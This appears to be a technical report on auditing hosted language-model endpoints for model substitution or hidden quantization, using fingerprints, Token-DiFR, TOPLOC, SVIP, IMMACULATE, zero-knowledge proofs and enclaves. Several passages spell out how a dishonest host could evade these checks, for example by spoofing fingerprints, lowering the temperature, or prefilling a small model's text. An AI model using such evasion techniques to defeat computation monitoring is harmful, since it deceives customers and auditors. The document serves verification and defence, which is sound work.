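| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
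| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek V3 0324 | 1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |

Another three endpoints matched the right model but were unusually far from its reference. In a controlled test with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so chance does not explain the 11 mismatches.

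Some of the matches are hard to believe, though. Two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints most resembled GLM-4 9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025, which a 9-billion-parameter chat model could not plausibly do. LLMmap picks the closest entry in its database, so it can correctly detect a difference and still identify the wrong model. Two other endpoints matched a larger and more expensive model than the one advertised, which a reseller would have no obvious reason to provide. The controlled test included neither of those advertised models, so LLMmap may be confusing them with their larger relatives.

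Lin and colleagues studied ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many developers' models through one interface. They sent 55 questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and required each answer to list its reasoning steps in a fixed format. Classifiers trained on answers from the official APIs then judged whether each gateway's answers came from the claimed model. They used features such as correctness, length and the number of steps. This table gives the share of answers that the classifiers attributed to the claimed model:

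| Claimed model | Official API | Gateways tested | Highest gateway | Lowest gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 10 | 95% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 9 | 97% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 6 | 96% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 6 | 97% | 58% |

Of these 31 combinations of gateway and model, 11 scored above 90% and six scored below 60%. One gateway scored 13%, but this does not mean that it diverted 87% of requests, because a hidden system prompt or a lower reasoning setting would also change the length and correctness of the answers. But in another test, its GPT-5 endpoint recalled an earlier fact at the end of a 25-turn conversation in only one of five runs, compared with at least four for the official API. Either a weaker model or a gateway that silently drops the start of long conversations could explain this.

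Neither study gives a rate of substitution among established hosts of open models. *Real Money, Fake Models* excluded OpenRouter and other services that disclose where they send requests. Six of its endpoints were for DeepSeek's open models, but they came from the same three resellers. The closest comparison is *API-TAIL*, which rarely flagged any of the 26 open-model endpoints described in the previous section.

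### What a match is worth

A fingerprint match makes it unlikely that the host has replaced the advertised model with an unrelated one for all requests. It is much weaker evidence about precision, settings or the quality of the answers. All three resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models* passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's score on a medical exam fell from 84% on Google's API to about 37% at each of them. The researchers suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced its reasoning.

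A mismatch is more likely to indicate substitution where substitution is common. Suppose a test has Bruckner's error rate of 7.3% in both directions, and 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve a substitute. The test would reject about 46 of the 50, but also 69 of the 950 honest endpoints, so 60% of its rejections would be wrong. If half of the endpoints served a substitute, only 7% of its rejections would be wrong. The same result is therefore much stronger evidence against an anonymous reseller than against an established host. With an established host, an auditor should test against the reference weights before accusing anyone.

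Matches also go out of date, since a reseller can change its supplier at any time. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends repeating a few fingerprint questions every day or every few thousand requests. Research has shown that fingerprints can be spoofed, so even repeated matches are weak evidence about a host determined to deceive.

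## Checking a host by recomputing its answers

Fingerprints and statistical tests compare a sample of an endpoint's answers with a sample from another source. With an open-weight model, an auditor who has enough hardware can also check a single answer by running the published weights on the same prompt.

An auditor can generate the answer again and compare the two texts, but rounding sometimes makes them differ even when the host uses the weights it claims. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeats of a seeded run did not match the original. Once two answers differ at one token, the auditor can't usefully compare the rest.

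A better approach is to feed the host's finished answer into the reference model. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the host's earlier tokens, so one difference does not invalidate the rest of the comparison.

Checking an answer this way is also faster than generating it. A model generates one token at a time, but it can process a finished text in a single pass, called prefill, which handles many tokens in parallel. *DiFR* puts prefill throughput at three to five times that of generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model whose developers relied on outside contributors' machines, describes checks up to 100 times faster than generation. The larger figure probably compares the time to check an answer with the time to generate it, while the smaller one compares the total output of busy servers.

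The auditor still has to load the model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, so most customers would have to rent a large server or rely on someone else's audit.

### Scoring tokens with a shared seed

At temperatures above zero, the software makes its choices using random numbers calculated from a starting number called a seed, so an auditor with the same seed and sampling code can reproduce those numbers. *DiFR* uses this in a method called Token-DiFR.

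The model gives every candidate token a raw score, called a logit. vLLM and most other modern engines then add a random number to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. These random numbers, called Gumbel noise, follow a distribution that ensures each token is picked with the probability the model assigns it. The noise scales in proportion to the temperature.

The auditor adds the same noise to the reference model's logits and calculates a margin for the token that the host returned:

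Margin = highest reference total − reference total of the host's token

Suppose a host secretly runs a 4-bit copy at temperature 1, and the next word could be "rain", "snow" or "sun" (all numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Shared noise | Reference logit | Reference total | 4-bit logit | 4-bit total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | **5.4** |
| snow | 0.9 | 4.6 | **5.5** | 4.4 | 5.3 |
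| sun | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

The host returns "rain", but the reference would have chosen "snow", so the margin is 5.5 − 5.2 = 0.3. An honest host whose logits differed from the reference's by 0.01 would have chosen "snow" and had a margin of zero.

A single margin is weak evidence, because an honest host occasionally returns a different token when two totals are almost tied. The auditor therefore caps extreme margins, averages them over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest deployments. For Llama 3.1 8B, honest deployments returned the reference's token about 99% of the time. A 4-bit copy returned it 92% of the time, so most of the copy's tokens don't help the auditor detect it.

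### How many tokens an audit needs

The researchers tested Token-DiFR on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) for the largest, a Qwen3 model, which was also the hardest to check.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.871 | 0.505 |
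| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

An auditor who wants few false accusations needs more tokens than these figures suggest. When the researchers considered only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, the 4-bit copy scored 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 at 1,000, while the FP8 cache needed 10,000. At a few dollars per million tokens, 10,000 tokens cost a few cents.

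*DiFR* reports that Token-DiFR detects 8-bit copies within a few thousand tokens, a large improvement on the statistical tests, which hardly detected them. The small change in temperature was hard to detect here because the honest pool included two types of chip, which made honest margins vary more. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the auditor's hardware and software matched the host's.

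The shared seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, an auditor can check the average surprisal of the host's tokens under the reference model, but a host can manipulate that average. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B tends to produce slightly more surprising text, and lowering its temperature to about 0.89 cancels the difference. With the temperature lowered, the surprisal check performed close to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the copy.

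The results depend heavily on which deployments count as honest. When the researchers ran the official Qwen3 weights in Hugging Face's software, the average margin was 0.06, slightly higher than the 0.05 for a 4-bit copy in vLLM. Their main results don't count the Hugging Face runs as honest deployments. An auditor who did the same could accuse a host of quantizing the model when the host had only chosen a different engine. The two smaller models did not have this problem.

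### Checking hosts at temperature zero

At temperature zero the noise has no effect, so the auditor doesn't need a seed and can test any host of an open model. In November 2025 the researchers sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and checked about 500,000 tokens per host. They compared the scores with those of four local copies: BF16, FP8, BF16 with an FP8 cache, and 4-bit.

Groq's endpoint scored between the BF16 copy and the one with an FP8 cache, which fits the near-BF16 service Groq advertised. SiliconFlow's endpoint matched its advertised FP8. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. Recomputation is sensitive to such differences, so an auditor has to rule them out before drawing conclusions about the weights.

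A dishonest host could also serve the correct model at temperature zero and a cheaper one otherwise. To prevent this, auditors need to check ordinary traffic, which requires some help from the host.

### Hashes of internal activations

Comparing tokens is a crude check because two different calculations often produce the same token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the host also send a compact record of the model's activations.

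The host takes the 128 largest activations in the model's final hidden layer and encodes their positions and values as a polynomial. The auditor runs the reference model over the prompt and answer, then checks whether its own activations at those positions are close enough. Similar activations give similar results, unlike with an ordinary file hash, which changes completely if one bit changes. Rounding changes the large values only slightly, while a different model or prompt changes where they occur.

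Each record takes 258 bytes and covers 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. For Llama 3.1 8B, sending all the final-layer activations for 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes (32 × 4,096 × 2), roughly a thousand times more. Creating a record took the host 0.26 milliseconds, and checking took 81 milliseconds. In the tests by Ong and colleagues, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

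*DiFR*, however, reports that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization. Both findings are plausible, since Ong and colleagues found only a narrow gap between FP8 and BF16. A threshold that falls within this gap for a few models could easily miss it for others, so an auditor should calibrate the threshold separately for each model. Subtle prompt changes or light further training can also go undetected.

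*DiFR* also proposes an alternative called Activation-DiFR. The host and the auditor use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, and each multiplies its activations by that matrix to get a short list of numbers. The distance between the two lists is the score. For the Qwen3 model, Activation-DiFR needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, compared with about 300 for Token-DiFR. Activation-DiFR also needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

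All activation checks have a serious weakness because they show that the text and the activations fit together, but not that the advertised model generated the text. A host could write the answer with a small model, run the advertised model over it once, and send valid records. *DiFR* argues that this would cost as much as honest service, but it also estimates that prefill has three to five times the throughput of generation, so the host might still save money on long answers. Token-DiFR would catch this because the small model would often produce different tokens from the reference.

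### A check that customers can run without the weights

Each TOPLOC check requires running the full model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training a small network in advance. The host passes the model's final-layer activations for the prompt through one part of this network and returns the resulting vector, which is about 4 kilobytes. The customer runs the vector through the other part to get a prediction, then compares it with a label calculated from the prompt. The network is trained only on the advertised model's activations, so another model's activations should give the wrong prediction.

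If the host knew the correct label, it could invent a suitable vector without running any model. This attack worked 99.9% of the time. To prevent it, the label also depends on a secret that a third-party platform gives to the customer but not the host. The platform replaces each secret after 400 to 600 prompts and eventually retrains the network. Retraining takes less than 90 minutes.

For advertised models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly rejected an honest host on 3% to 4.4% of prompts and accepted a smaller substitute on fewer than 3%. Sun and colleagues calculate that using 30 prompts brings both error rates below 1 in 100,000, even if each is 5% on a single prompt, assuming a dishonest host substitutes every request. They did not test quantized copies or substitutes with more than 7 billion parameters. Because the vector depends only on the prompt, a host could in principle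 run the advertised model on the prompt and let a cheaper one write the answer.

### The value of spot checks

An auditor doesn't have to check every answer. Suppose a host alters a share q of its requests, and the auditor checks n at random with a perfectly reliable method. Each check has a 1 − q chance of landing on an unaltered request, so the chance of catching at least one altered request is:

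1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share altered | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 2,995 |

The total number of requests does not appear in the formula, so a host that serves a billion requests a day needs no more checks than one that serves a million.

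If the auditor judges each answer separately, halving the share of altered answers only doubles the number of checks needed, as with single tells in IRIS. If the auditor instead averages the margins over all answers and a tenth of them come from a 4-bit copy, the excess is only a tenth of what it would be if they all did. With Token-DiFR, a single answer of about 1,000 tokens is long enough to detect 4-bit weights.

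The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks, as it does with the number of hosts. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 29 checks at 5%, each check needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.18%.

The host must also be unable to predict which answers will be checked. A customer who saves the seeds or activation records can decide later which ordinary answers to check. *INTELLECT-2* combines random checks with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work, so contributors have a reason to be honest every time.

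### Random audits with IMMACULATE

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to hosts that keep their weights secret, though the method would work for open models too. The host first publishes a hash of the full-precision model. For each request, it records its logits and sends the customer a hash of that record, so it can't change the record later. This takes at most about 1 kilobyte of storage per token.

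The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor asks for a proof of how far the recorded logits are from those of the full-precision model. The proof reveals only the distances, not the weights. Each token's distance is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For Llama 3 70B, this distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens when the model was served honestly in BF16, 1.7% when it was served in FP8, and 11% when the 8-billion-parameter Llama replaced it.

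An answer counts as suspicious if it has too many such tokens. Guo and colleagues set very strict limits and estimated a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. They had to extrapolate that rate from a few thousand honest requests, none of which raised an alarm. With these limits, a single check detected a substituted model in 42% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. It detected FP8 in only 1.3% to 10.3% of cases.

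If a check detects a share d of altered answers, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − dq)ⁿ. With 10% of requests altered and a detection rate of 1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of detecting at least one altered answer. At a detection rate of 42%, 70 checks are enough. The method assumes that a dishonest host alters at least 10% of requests, since smaller savings would hardly be worth the risk. It could miss a host that alters answers only for a small group of customers.

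Recording the logits reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference in the prototype, which ran them in a protected area of a processor (explained in the next section). Guo and colleagues call this negligible because they expect audits of fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests, and even that rate would add only 0.4% to 0.9% to total running time. But at a host with a million requests a day, 3,000 daily audits would take longer than all its ordinary work. For an open model, the host could instead give the auditor the recorded logits and let the auditor do the recomputation.

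### What a host has to provide

The methods require different help from the host:

| Method | What the host provides | Does the auditor need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR at temperature zero | Only the answer | Yes |
| Token-DiFR on ordinary traffic | A seed setting, its sampling code and its settings | Yes |
| TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR | A record of activations with each answer | Yes |
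| SVIP | A vector for each prompt | No, but a platform must train the network |
| IMMACULATE | Hashes of the model and logits, and proofs on request | No |

A seed setting alone is not enough to reproduce a host's answers, because engines can turn the same seed into different random numbers. *DiFR* recommends that hosts adopt one standard sampling procedure, such as vLLM's, or at least offer it as an option. Hosts can also help by naming their engine version and chip type, since small changes are easier to detect when the checker's setup closely matches the host's.

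The clearest examples of real use come from networks that rent computing power from strangers. Prime Intellect's *synthetic 2* announcement says the company uses a newer version of TOPLOC to check the machines that people contribute to its network. Singh (2025) describes LOGIC, a similar method for a decentralized network. LOGIC uses log-probabilities and recomputes only ten tokens per check. Inference.net, which published the method, calls it production-ready. In both cases a network operator is checking its suppliers, and there is little sign that established hosts offer ordinary API customers anything similar.

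*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of hosted models. In these studies, all the cryptographic and hardware protections against a dishonest host required the host's cooperation. Model Equality Testing was the only check of a host's honesty in the review that customers could run alone. Customers who can run the model themselves can also use Token-DiFR at temperature zero.

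### Faults that recomputation misses

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference, complicates these checks. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or replaces them. Done properly, this gives the same output distribution as the large model alone, but it uses random numbers differently, so an ordinary Token-DiFR check would not apply. *DiFR* outlines, but does not test, a version of the check in which the host records how it chose each token. TOPLOC cannot detect whether a host used speculative decoding.

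Recomputation also misses some of the most common faults in the benchmark results. If a host cuts off an answer at 16,000 tokens, every token before the cut can still match the reference. The tokens can also match when the model writes a correct tool call and the host's parser then breaks it. An auditor can catch the first fault by checking whether each answer finished normally. To catch the second, the auditor needs both the model's raw tokens and the structured reply that the customer received.

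## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

Most of the checks in the previous section need an auditor who can run the model. Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware give customers evidence without this requirement, but both need the host's cooperation. For a cryptographic proof, the host sends a file that an ordinary computer can check. With trusted hardware, a chip signs a statement about the software it loaded.

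### How a proof of inference works

The host first commits to the weights. It hashes them in small pieces, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one short hash remains, and publishes that hash before it answers any requests. If the host later changes a weight, the weights will no longer match the published hash.

Next, the proof software expresses the model's computation as equations between whole numbers. Multiplication and addition translate directly, but exponentials and similar functions don't, so the software replaces them with lookup tables.

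The host must then show that the equations hold, without the customer repeating all the work. Random numbers make this possible. Suppose the host claims that matrix A times matrix B equals C:

| | A | B | C (claimed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First row** | 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 4, 6 |
| **Second row** | 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 10, 13 |

The last number in C should be 12. To detect the error, the customer picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7, and multiplies B by them, which gives 10 and 26. Multiplying A by that result gives 62 and 134. If C were equal to A times B, multiplying C by 5 and 7 would give the same two numbers, but it gives 62 and 141.

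With large matrices, this check takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If the arithmetic uses a range of about 2 billion values, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most about 1 in 2 billion. Real systems repeat the check across the whole model and make the host do most of the remaining work. They also derive the random numbers from a hash of everything the host has already sent, so the host can't choose numbers that would let a wrong result pass.

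In a zero-knowledge proof, the host also uses random masks to hide the values it sends, so the customer can check that the equations hold without learning anything about the weights.

### What open weights change

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for open-weight models that leaves out the masks that would hide the weights. Each proof reveals some encoded combinations of the weights, and an observer could calculate every weight from about 19,000 proofs. This would be a serious leak for a closed model, but anyone can already download an open model's weights. Anyone can also recompute the published hash from the checkpoint, so customers don't have to trust the host's version of it.

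The certainty of a proof is still useful, because recomputation has to allow for rounding and so gives only a statistical judgment. A Sable proof covers every token exactly, and a false claim has about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of passing on each attempt. An auditor can check the proof months later without loading the model.

Some secrecy still matters because a proof without masks also exposes parts of the computation on the customer's prompt. If one proof covered several customers' requests, each customer would need to see the others' prompts to check it.

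### Costs from zkLLM to FlashProve-Next

Proofs need exact arithmetic, but floating-point results depend on the order in which numbers are added. Most systems therefore prove the computations of a fixed-point or integer copy of the model, which uses whole numbers with agreed scales. The proof applies to the host's answers only if the host serves this copy.

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved 2,048 tokens of computation by a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The proof took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 GPU, according to Solberg.

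*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately, so several machines can share the work. It uses lookup tables with 65,536 entries, which changed the model's ability to predict text by less than 0.01%. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, and the smallest GPT-2 model has a width of 768, so the times for GPT-2 are projections.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves a random sample of the actual floating-point computation. Song is an independent researcher, and the system is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve, which also appeared in November 2026.

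| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | about 14 minutes on one GPU (projected) | about 6 minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 threads (projected) | a fixed-point copy |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | an integer copy |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for one response | 11 seconds | a sample of the floating-point computation |

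Sable handles a model about 260 times larger than GPT-2, but its proof is 141 megabytes, compared with 83 kilobytes for NanoZK. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because it ran on a newer GPU.

Anthropic's FlashProve works with a much larger model, the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, and keeps the weights secret. Solberg reports that it proved 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds. It also uses an integer copy of the model, and by default each proof checks only one generated token.

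A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At $1 per million tokens, the request itself would cost about 0.4 cents. Proving every answer would be far too expensive for most customers, but spot checks are affordable. The 299 random checks needed for a 95% chance of catching a host that alters 1% of its answers would cost about $19.

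Long answers are a problem for Sable. It proved a sequence of 16,384 tokens in under seven minutes, but ran out of memory at 32,000 on a GPU with 96 gigabytes. Reasoning models can exceed 32,000 tokens on hard problems.

The integer copy also behaves differently from the original. At temperature zero, Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the BF16 model at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher, while an FP8 version's was 0.7% higher. On two Qwen3 models, the copies scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. This accuracy may be good enough for many customers, but a sensitive statistical test against the official weights would probably reject an endpoint serving one of these copies.

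### What FlashProve-Next guarantees

With FlashProve-Next, the host runs its usual inference engine and records the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication and attention step. After responding, the host commits to this record. The customer or an auditor then supplies a random seed that determines which parts the host must prove.

For each sampled part, the proof recalculates the output from the recorded input and accepts a difference only if honest rounding could have produced it. Every calculation starts from a recorded input, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

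The main experiment used 153 samples: 51 from the processing of the prompt, 51 from the computation behind the answer, and 51 from the choice of tokens. If at least half of the work in one group is wrong, the probability that all 51 samples miss the errors is at most (½)⁵¹. A dishonest host might try many times to get a selection that misses them, so Song allows for 2³⁰ attempts, about a billion. This raises the bound to 2³⁰ × 2⁻⁵¹ = 2⁻²¹, or about 1 in 2 million.

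An accepted proof therefore means that less than half of the computation in each group, and less than half of the token choices, broke the rules. The most likely forms of cheating far exceed these limits. When a request goes to a smaller model, almost all of the computation fails. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit and FP8 copies each failed on 68% of the computation, weighted by compute, or 100% when Song also counted the steps that relied on faulty ones.

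In another test, with only 12 samples, the system accepted an honest response and rejected all 13 attacks, including 4-bit weights, skipped layers and a changed system prompt.

The tolerances would still let a host use a cheaper model to choose just under half of the tokens in every response and pass each time, though it would have to keep both models in memory. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would require 1,008 samples and make proofs about 6.6 times more expensive.

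On long prompts, a host could also skip earlier tokens that barely affect the answer without being detected, because the resulting error can be smaller than ordinary rounding error. On Qwen3-4B with 32,768 tokens, Song estimates that a host could save 52% to 55% of the computation this way, or 33% to 37% if it also had to record one more number at each attention step. These are upper limits, since they assume the host knows exactly which tokens to skip.

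Song also excludes a more unusual attack, in which the host sets the prompt's intermediate results to zero after an early layer. Song estimates that this would let the host skip about 70% of the work on the prompt. Nobody has measured how much it would damage the answers.

An honest host can also fail because PyTorch, the library that ran the model, adds some partial sums at lower precision by default. With this setting, three-quarters of the tested results from two types of prompt calculation fell outside the tolerance on Qwen3-0.6B. A host would have to turn the setting off before offering proofs.

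The system is far from ready for large commercial models. The largest model with a proof of a full response has 4 billion parameters, and that proof used only six samples. For Qwen3-0.6B, proving a response took 103 times as long as generating it. Song suggests proving at most 1% of responses, but proving 1% would still roughly double a host's computing needs. Recording the data also reduced throughput by 1% to 13% on Qwen3-4B.

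### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor. It is meant to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside.

When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the code it loads. That code can then hash the weights and add the result to the enclave's report. The chip signs this report, called an attestation, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones. For an open-weight model, the customer can compare the weight hash with a hash of the developer's own checkpoint.

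The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the enclave. Otherwise a host could show a valid attestation from one machine and answer from another.

An enclave runs the normal floating-point model, so it adds much less overhead than a proof. Song cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with this kind of protection. Throughput fell by 15.4% when the GPU handled one request at a time, but by only 2.9% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to the load on a busy host.

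*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) lists Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services as large companies that offer enclaves. Hosts can rent these machines, but a host's customers benefit only if the host passes the attestation on to them. CPU enclaves are widely available, while support on GPUs and other AI chips is less consistent. Large models are harder to protect because they run across many chips, all of which must be secured.

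Attackers have also broken enclaves by exploiting flaws in firmware, inferring secrets from timing or memory use, and tampering with the hardware itself. For an audit, the worst case is a stolen signing key, because the thief can sign false statements about any code. A host is well placed to attempt a physical attack because it usually controls the building that houses the machines. Attestation is therefore strong evidence when the risk is a careless host, but weaker when the host has the skill and motive to attack its own hardware.

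### Rechecking recorded blocks with AFTUNE

Jin and colleagues' proposed system, AFTUNE, uses an enclave only for checking. The model runs on ordinary chips. The host divides the model's layers into blocks, saves the intermediate results at the edges of each block, and sends the customer hashes of these results.

The customer can later choose blocks at random. For each one, a CPU enclave loads the block's weights, recalculates its output from the saved input, and checks that the result matches the saved output within a tolerance for rounding. It also checks the saved data against the hashes, so the host can't replace the data after learning which blocks the customer chose. Since each block needs only part of the model, the enclave doesn't have to hold all the weights.

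For example, a model with 60 layers could have 15 blocks of four layers each. If a host altered one block, checking three at random would find it 20% of the time, and ten such audits would raise the chance to 89%. A host that replaced the whole model would alter every block, so checking one block could be enough.

Small changes in precision may be harder to detect, because rounding errors grow over several layers even when the host is honest, and the tolerance has to allow for them. In Song's tests of a different system, an FP8 copy failed on 68% of the compute when the checks compared every matrix multiplication, but on only 3.3% when they compared results at layer boundaries. AFTUNE's blocks can span several layers, so how well it detects quantization will depend on how tight a tolerance it can use without rejecting honest hosts.

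AFTUNE was designed for closed models and also covers fine-tuning. An auditor of an open model could recompute the saved blocks on their own machine and avoid trusting an enclave. TOPLOC, from the previous section, allows a similar check with a much smaller record, but the auditor has to run the full model.

### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What the customer has to trust | Extra cost | What it covers |
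|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof (Sable) | Cryptography and the checking software | 41 to 50 times the original computation | Every token from an integer copy |
| Sampled proof (FlashProve-Next) | Cryptography, the checking software and the chosen tolerances | About 103 times the original computation for each proved response | The real computation, up to the thresholds |
| Whole model in an enclave | The chip maker, its keys and firmware, and the published code | About 3% to 15% of throughput on an H100 | All code and weights inside the enclave |
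| Block checks (AFTUNE) | The CPU maker and the chosen tolerance | Recording every run and recalculating the sampled blocks | The sampled blocks |

An enclave is the only one of these methods that a host could reasonably use for every request to a large model today. Proofs make more sense for occasional audits or disputes, especially if the customer doesn't want to rely on a chip maker. IMMACULATE, also from the previous section, combines the two by producing occasional proofs inside an enclave.

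### The boundary problem

A proof about the weights doesn't cover a system prompt, filter or router outside the computation it describes. Zhou and colleagues divide a hosted model into five layers: model supply, inference software, interface, prompt assembly and output use. A proof that certain weights produced certain tokens mainly covers the inference software and its link to the published model. The two routes to Gemini described earlier, which had very different rates of harmful compliance, could both have provided such a proof if the difference came from added instructions.

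In some systems, the proof also covers the prompt. With Sable, the customer converts the full prompt into tokens and uses them to check the proof. If the host added a hidden system prompt, the tokens don't match and the check fails, so an honest host has to disclose everything it adds. FlashProve-Next lets the host keep its system prompt secret but makes it commit to one. The customer then knows that the prompt hasn't changed, but not what it contains.

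Filters are harder to cover with proofs. If a filter rewrites an answer, the new text won't match a Sable proof. But if the filter blocks the request before the model runs, the host has no computation to prove. The first version of FlashProve-Next leaves out separate filter models and summaries of the model's reasoning.

A proof also applies only to the response that comes with it. A router could send one request to a host that offers proofs and the next to a host that doesn't, so the customer has to match each proof to their own prompt and answer, and treat a missing proof as a failed check. With enclaves, if the router needs to read the request, the encrypted connection ends at the router, and the customer must trust it to forward the text unchanged.

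Many of the faults that lowered benchmark scores also lie near this boundary. Sable proves that an answer ended normally or reached a stated length limit, so a host can't secretly cut it short, although the host can still set a low limit. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve accepts a shortened answer as complete. Neither kind of proof covers a parser that breaks a correct tool call after the model writes it.

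A host can close some of these gaps by putting the prompt template, filter and parser inside an enclave with the model. The attestation then covers all of them, but it only identifies the code, so someone still has to read that code to check whether it adds a hidden instruction or handles tool calls correctly.

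## What customers and regulators can ask of hosts

Many of the stronger checks need something from the host, such as a seed, an activation record or an attestation. Customers can ask for these in a contract, and regulators could require them. Hosts already publish some of what an auditor needs, but their promises vary widely.

### What hosts disclose

Routers collect much of this information. In June 2026, OpenRouter's *Provider Integration* required each host to declare the precision, context length, maximum output and support for features such as tool calls and log-probabilities of every model it wanted to list. If the model was on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, the host also had to name its page there. OpenRouter ran baseline tests before it made the endpoint public.

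These declarations come from the host, and a Hugging Face page's name doesn't identify a checkpoint, because the page's owner can replace the files. OpenRouter lets customers filter hosts by 11 precision formats or by "unknown". The list now has separate entries for MXFP4 and NVFP4, which are more specific than the plain FP4 label. But Willison observed in 2025 that customers who know the precision may still be unable to predict how well an endpoint performs.

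Some hosts publish the precision of the models they serve. When Together AI added MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, it stated the format (NVFP4) next to the price. Fireworks AI lets customers look up a model's default precision and tells them that quantization cuts costs by 30% to 50% and may slightly change the output.

### Promises about the weights

In its *Model Catalog*, Cerebras commits to serving the original weights under existing model names "without modification". If it ever offers pruned models, which have some parts removed, it will give them separate names. But it also says it stores weights in a mix of 16, 8 and 4 bits and converts them back for the calculation, so "modification" seems to cover pruning and similar changes but not quantization. This affects auditors because *Token Arena* used Cerebras' gpt-oss-120b endpoint as its BF16 reference.

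According to Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Inference*, the company serves a model only if the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from an unquantized reference is below about 0.007 and its token rejection rate is below about 3%. If the divergence is an average per token in natural logarithms, the first limit keeps the average total variation distance below √(0.007 ÷ 2), or about 0.06. At a typical token, the endpoint could then give a word a probability of 50% where the reference gives it 56%. These limits still allow a detectable difference, but a customer can test a numerical limit much more easily than a general promise of quality. Fireworks AI's standard service-level agreement covers only throughput on reserved capacity, and its pay-per-token service has no such agreement.

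### Notice of changes

A host's promise about its current weights is of limited use if it can change them soon afterward. Together AI's *Deprecations* describes two kinds of replacement. If the company considers a release an upgrade of the same model, it gives three days' notice and then redirects requests for the old name to the new version. If the release has a different architecture or noticeably different behavior, customers get two weeks to switch to it themselves. An upgrade could therefore change the model a researcher is using partway through a two-week experiment.

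The company decides which releases count as upgrades. It redirects Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a model with twice as many parameters, and describes the two as the same lineage. The published list of active redirects seems out of date, since at least three of the five lead to models the same page lists as removed from the shared service.

Customers who need an old version can rent a dedicated endpoint, which runs on hardware reserved for them. Together AI offers some models this way on demand but requires a monthly reservation for DeepSeek R1.

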